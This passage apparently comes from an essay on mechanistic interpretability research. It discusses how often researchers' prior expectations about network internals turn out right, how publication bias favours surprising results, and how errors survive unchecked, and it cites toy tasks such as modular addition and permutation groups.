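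Researchers' expectations have often been right, at least in part. Olah predicted that a linear representation lay behind the Othello results. Guez and colleagues concluded from behaviour alone that their Sokoban network plans, and later researchers found the plans inside it. The network that compares pairs of objects matched an algorithm from psychology. Feucht and colleagues looked for the periods that earlier studies of addition had reported, and found them in Llama. In the disputed permutation networks, Stander and colleagues agreed with the first account about the neurons that handle even and odd permutations. During the work on the third account, team member Jacob Drori correctly predicted that the vectors would form a set that the group's matrices permute.

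Surprising results are probably over-reported, because a paper that overturns an accepted account is easier to publish and more likely to attract attention than one that confirms it. Researchers also choose projects with this in mind. Nanda recommends pursuing hypotheses that would be "big if true", which is sensible advice for an individual, but if everyone follows it, the published results will be a biased sample.

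Researchers also have less reason to keep checking a result that matches their expectations, so some errors survive because they are unsurprising. For example, Zhong and colleagues had put their supposed clock network online, and two years later Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the same file and found the disc in it. Other accounts that seem settled may not have been rechecked.

Studies that train many networks and report all of them better show how often accounts fail. Only about a third of the successful one-layer networks for modular addition had clean circles, and the account by Wu and colleagues fitted just over half of their S5 networks. So an account that describes one small network well often fails for another with the same task and design. These figures come from toy arithmetic problems, and nobody has comparable ones for language models. To get them, researchers would have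 to record their guesses about a model's procedure before examining its internals, as He and colleagues did with claims about a model's circuits.
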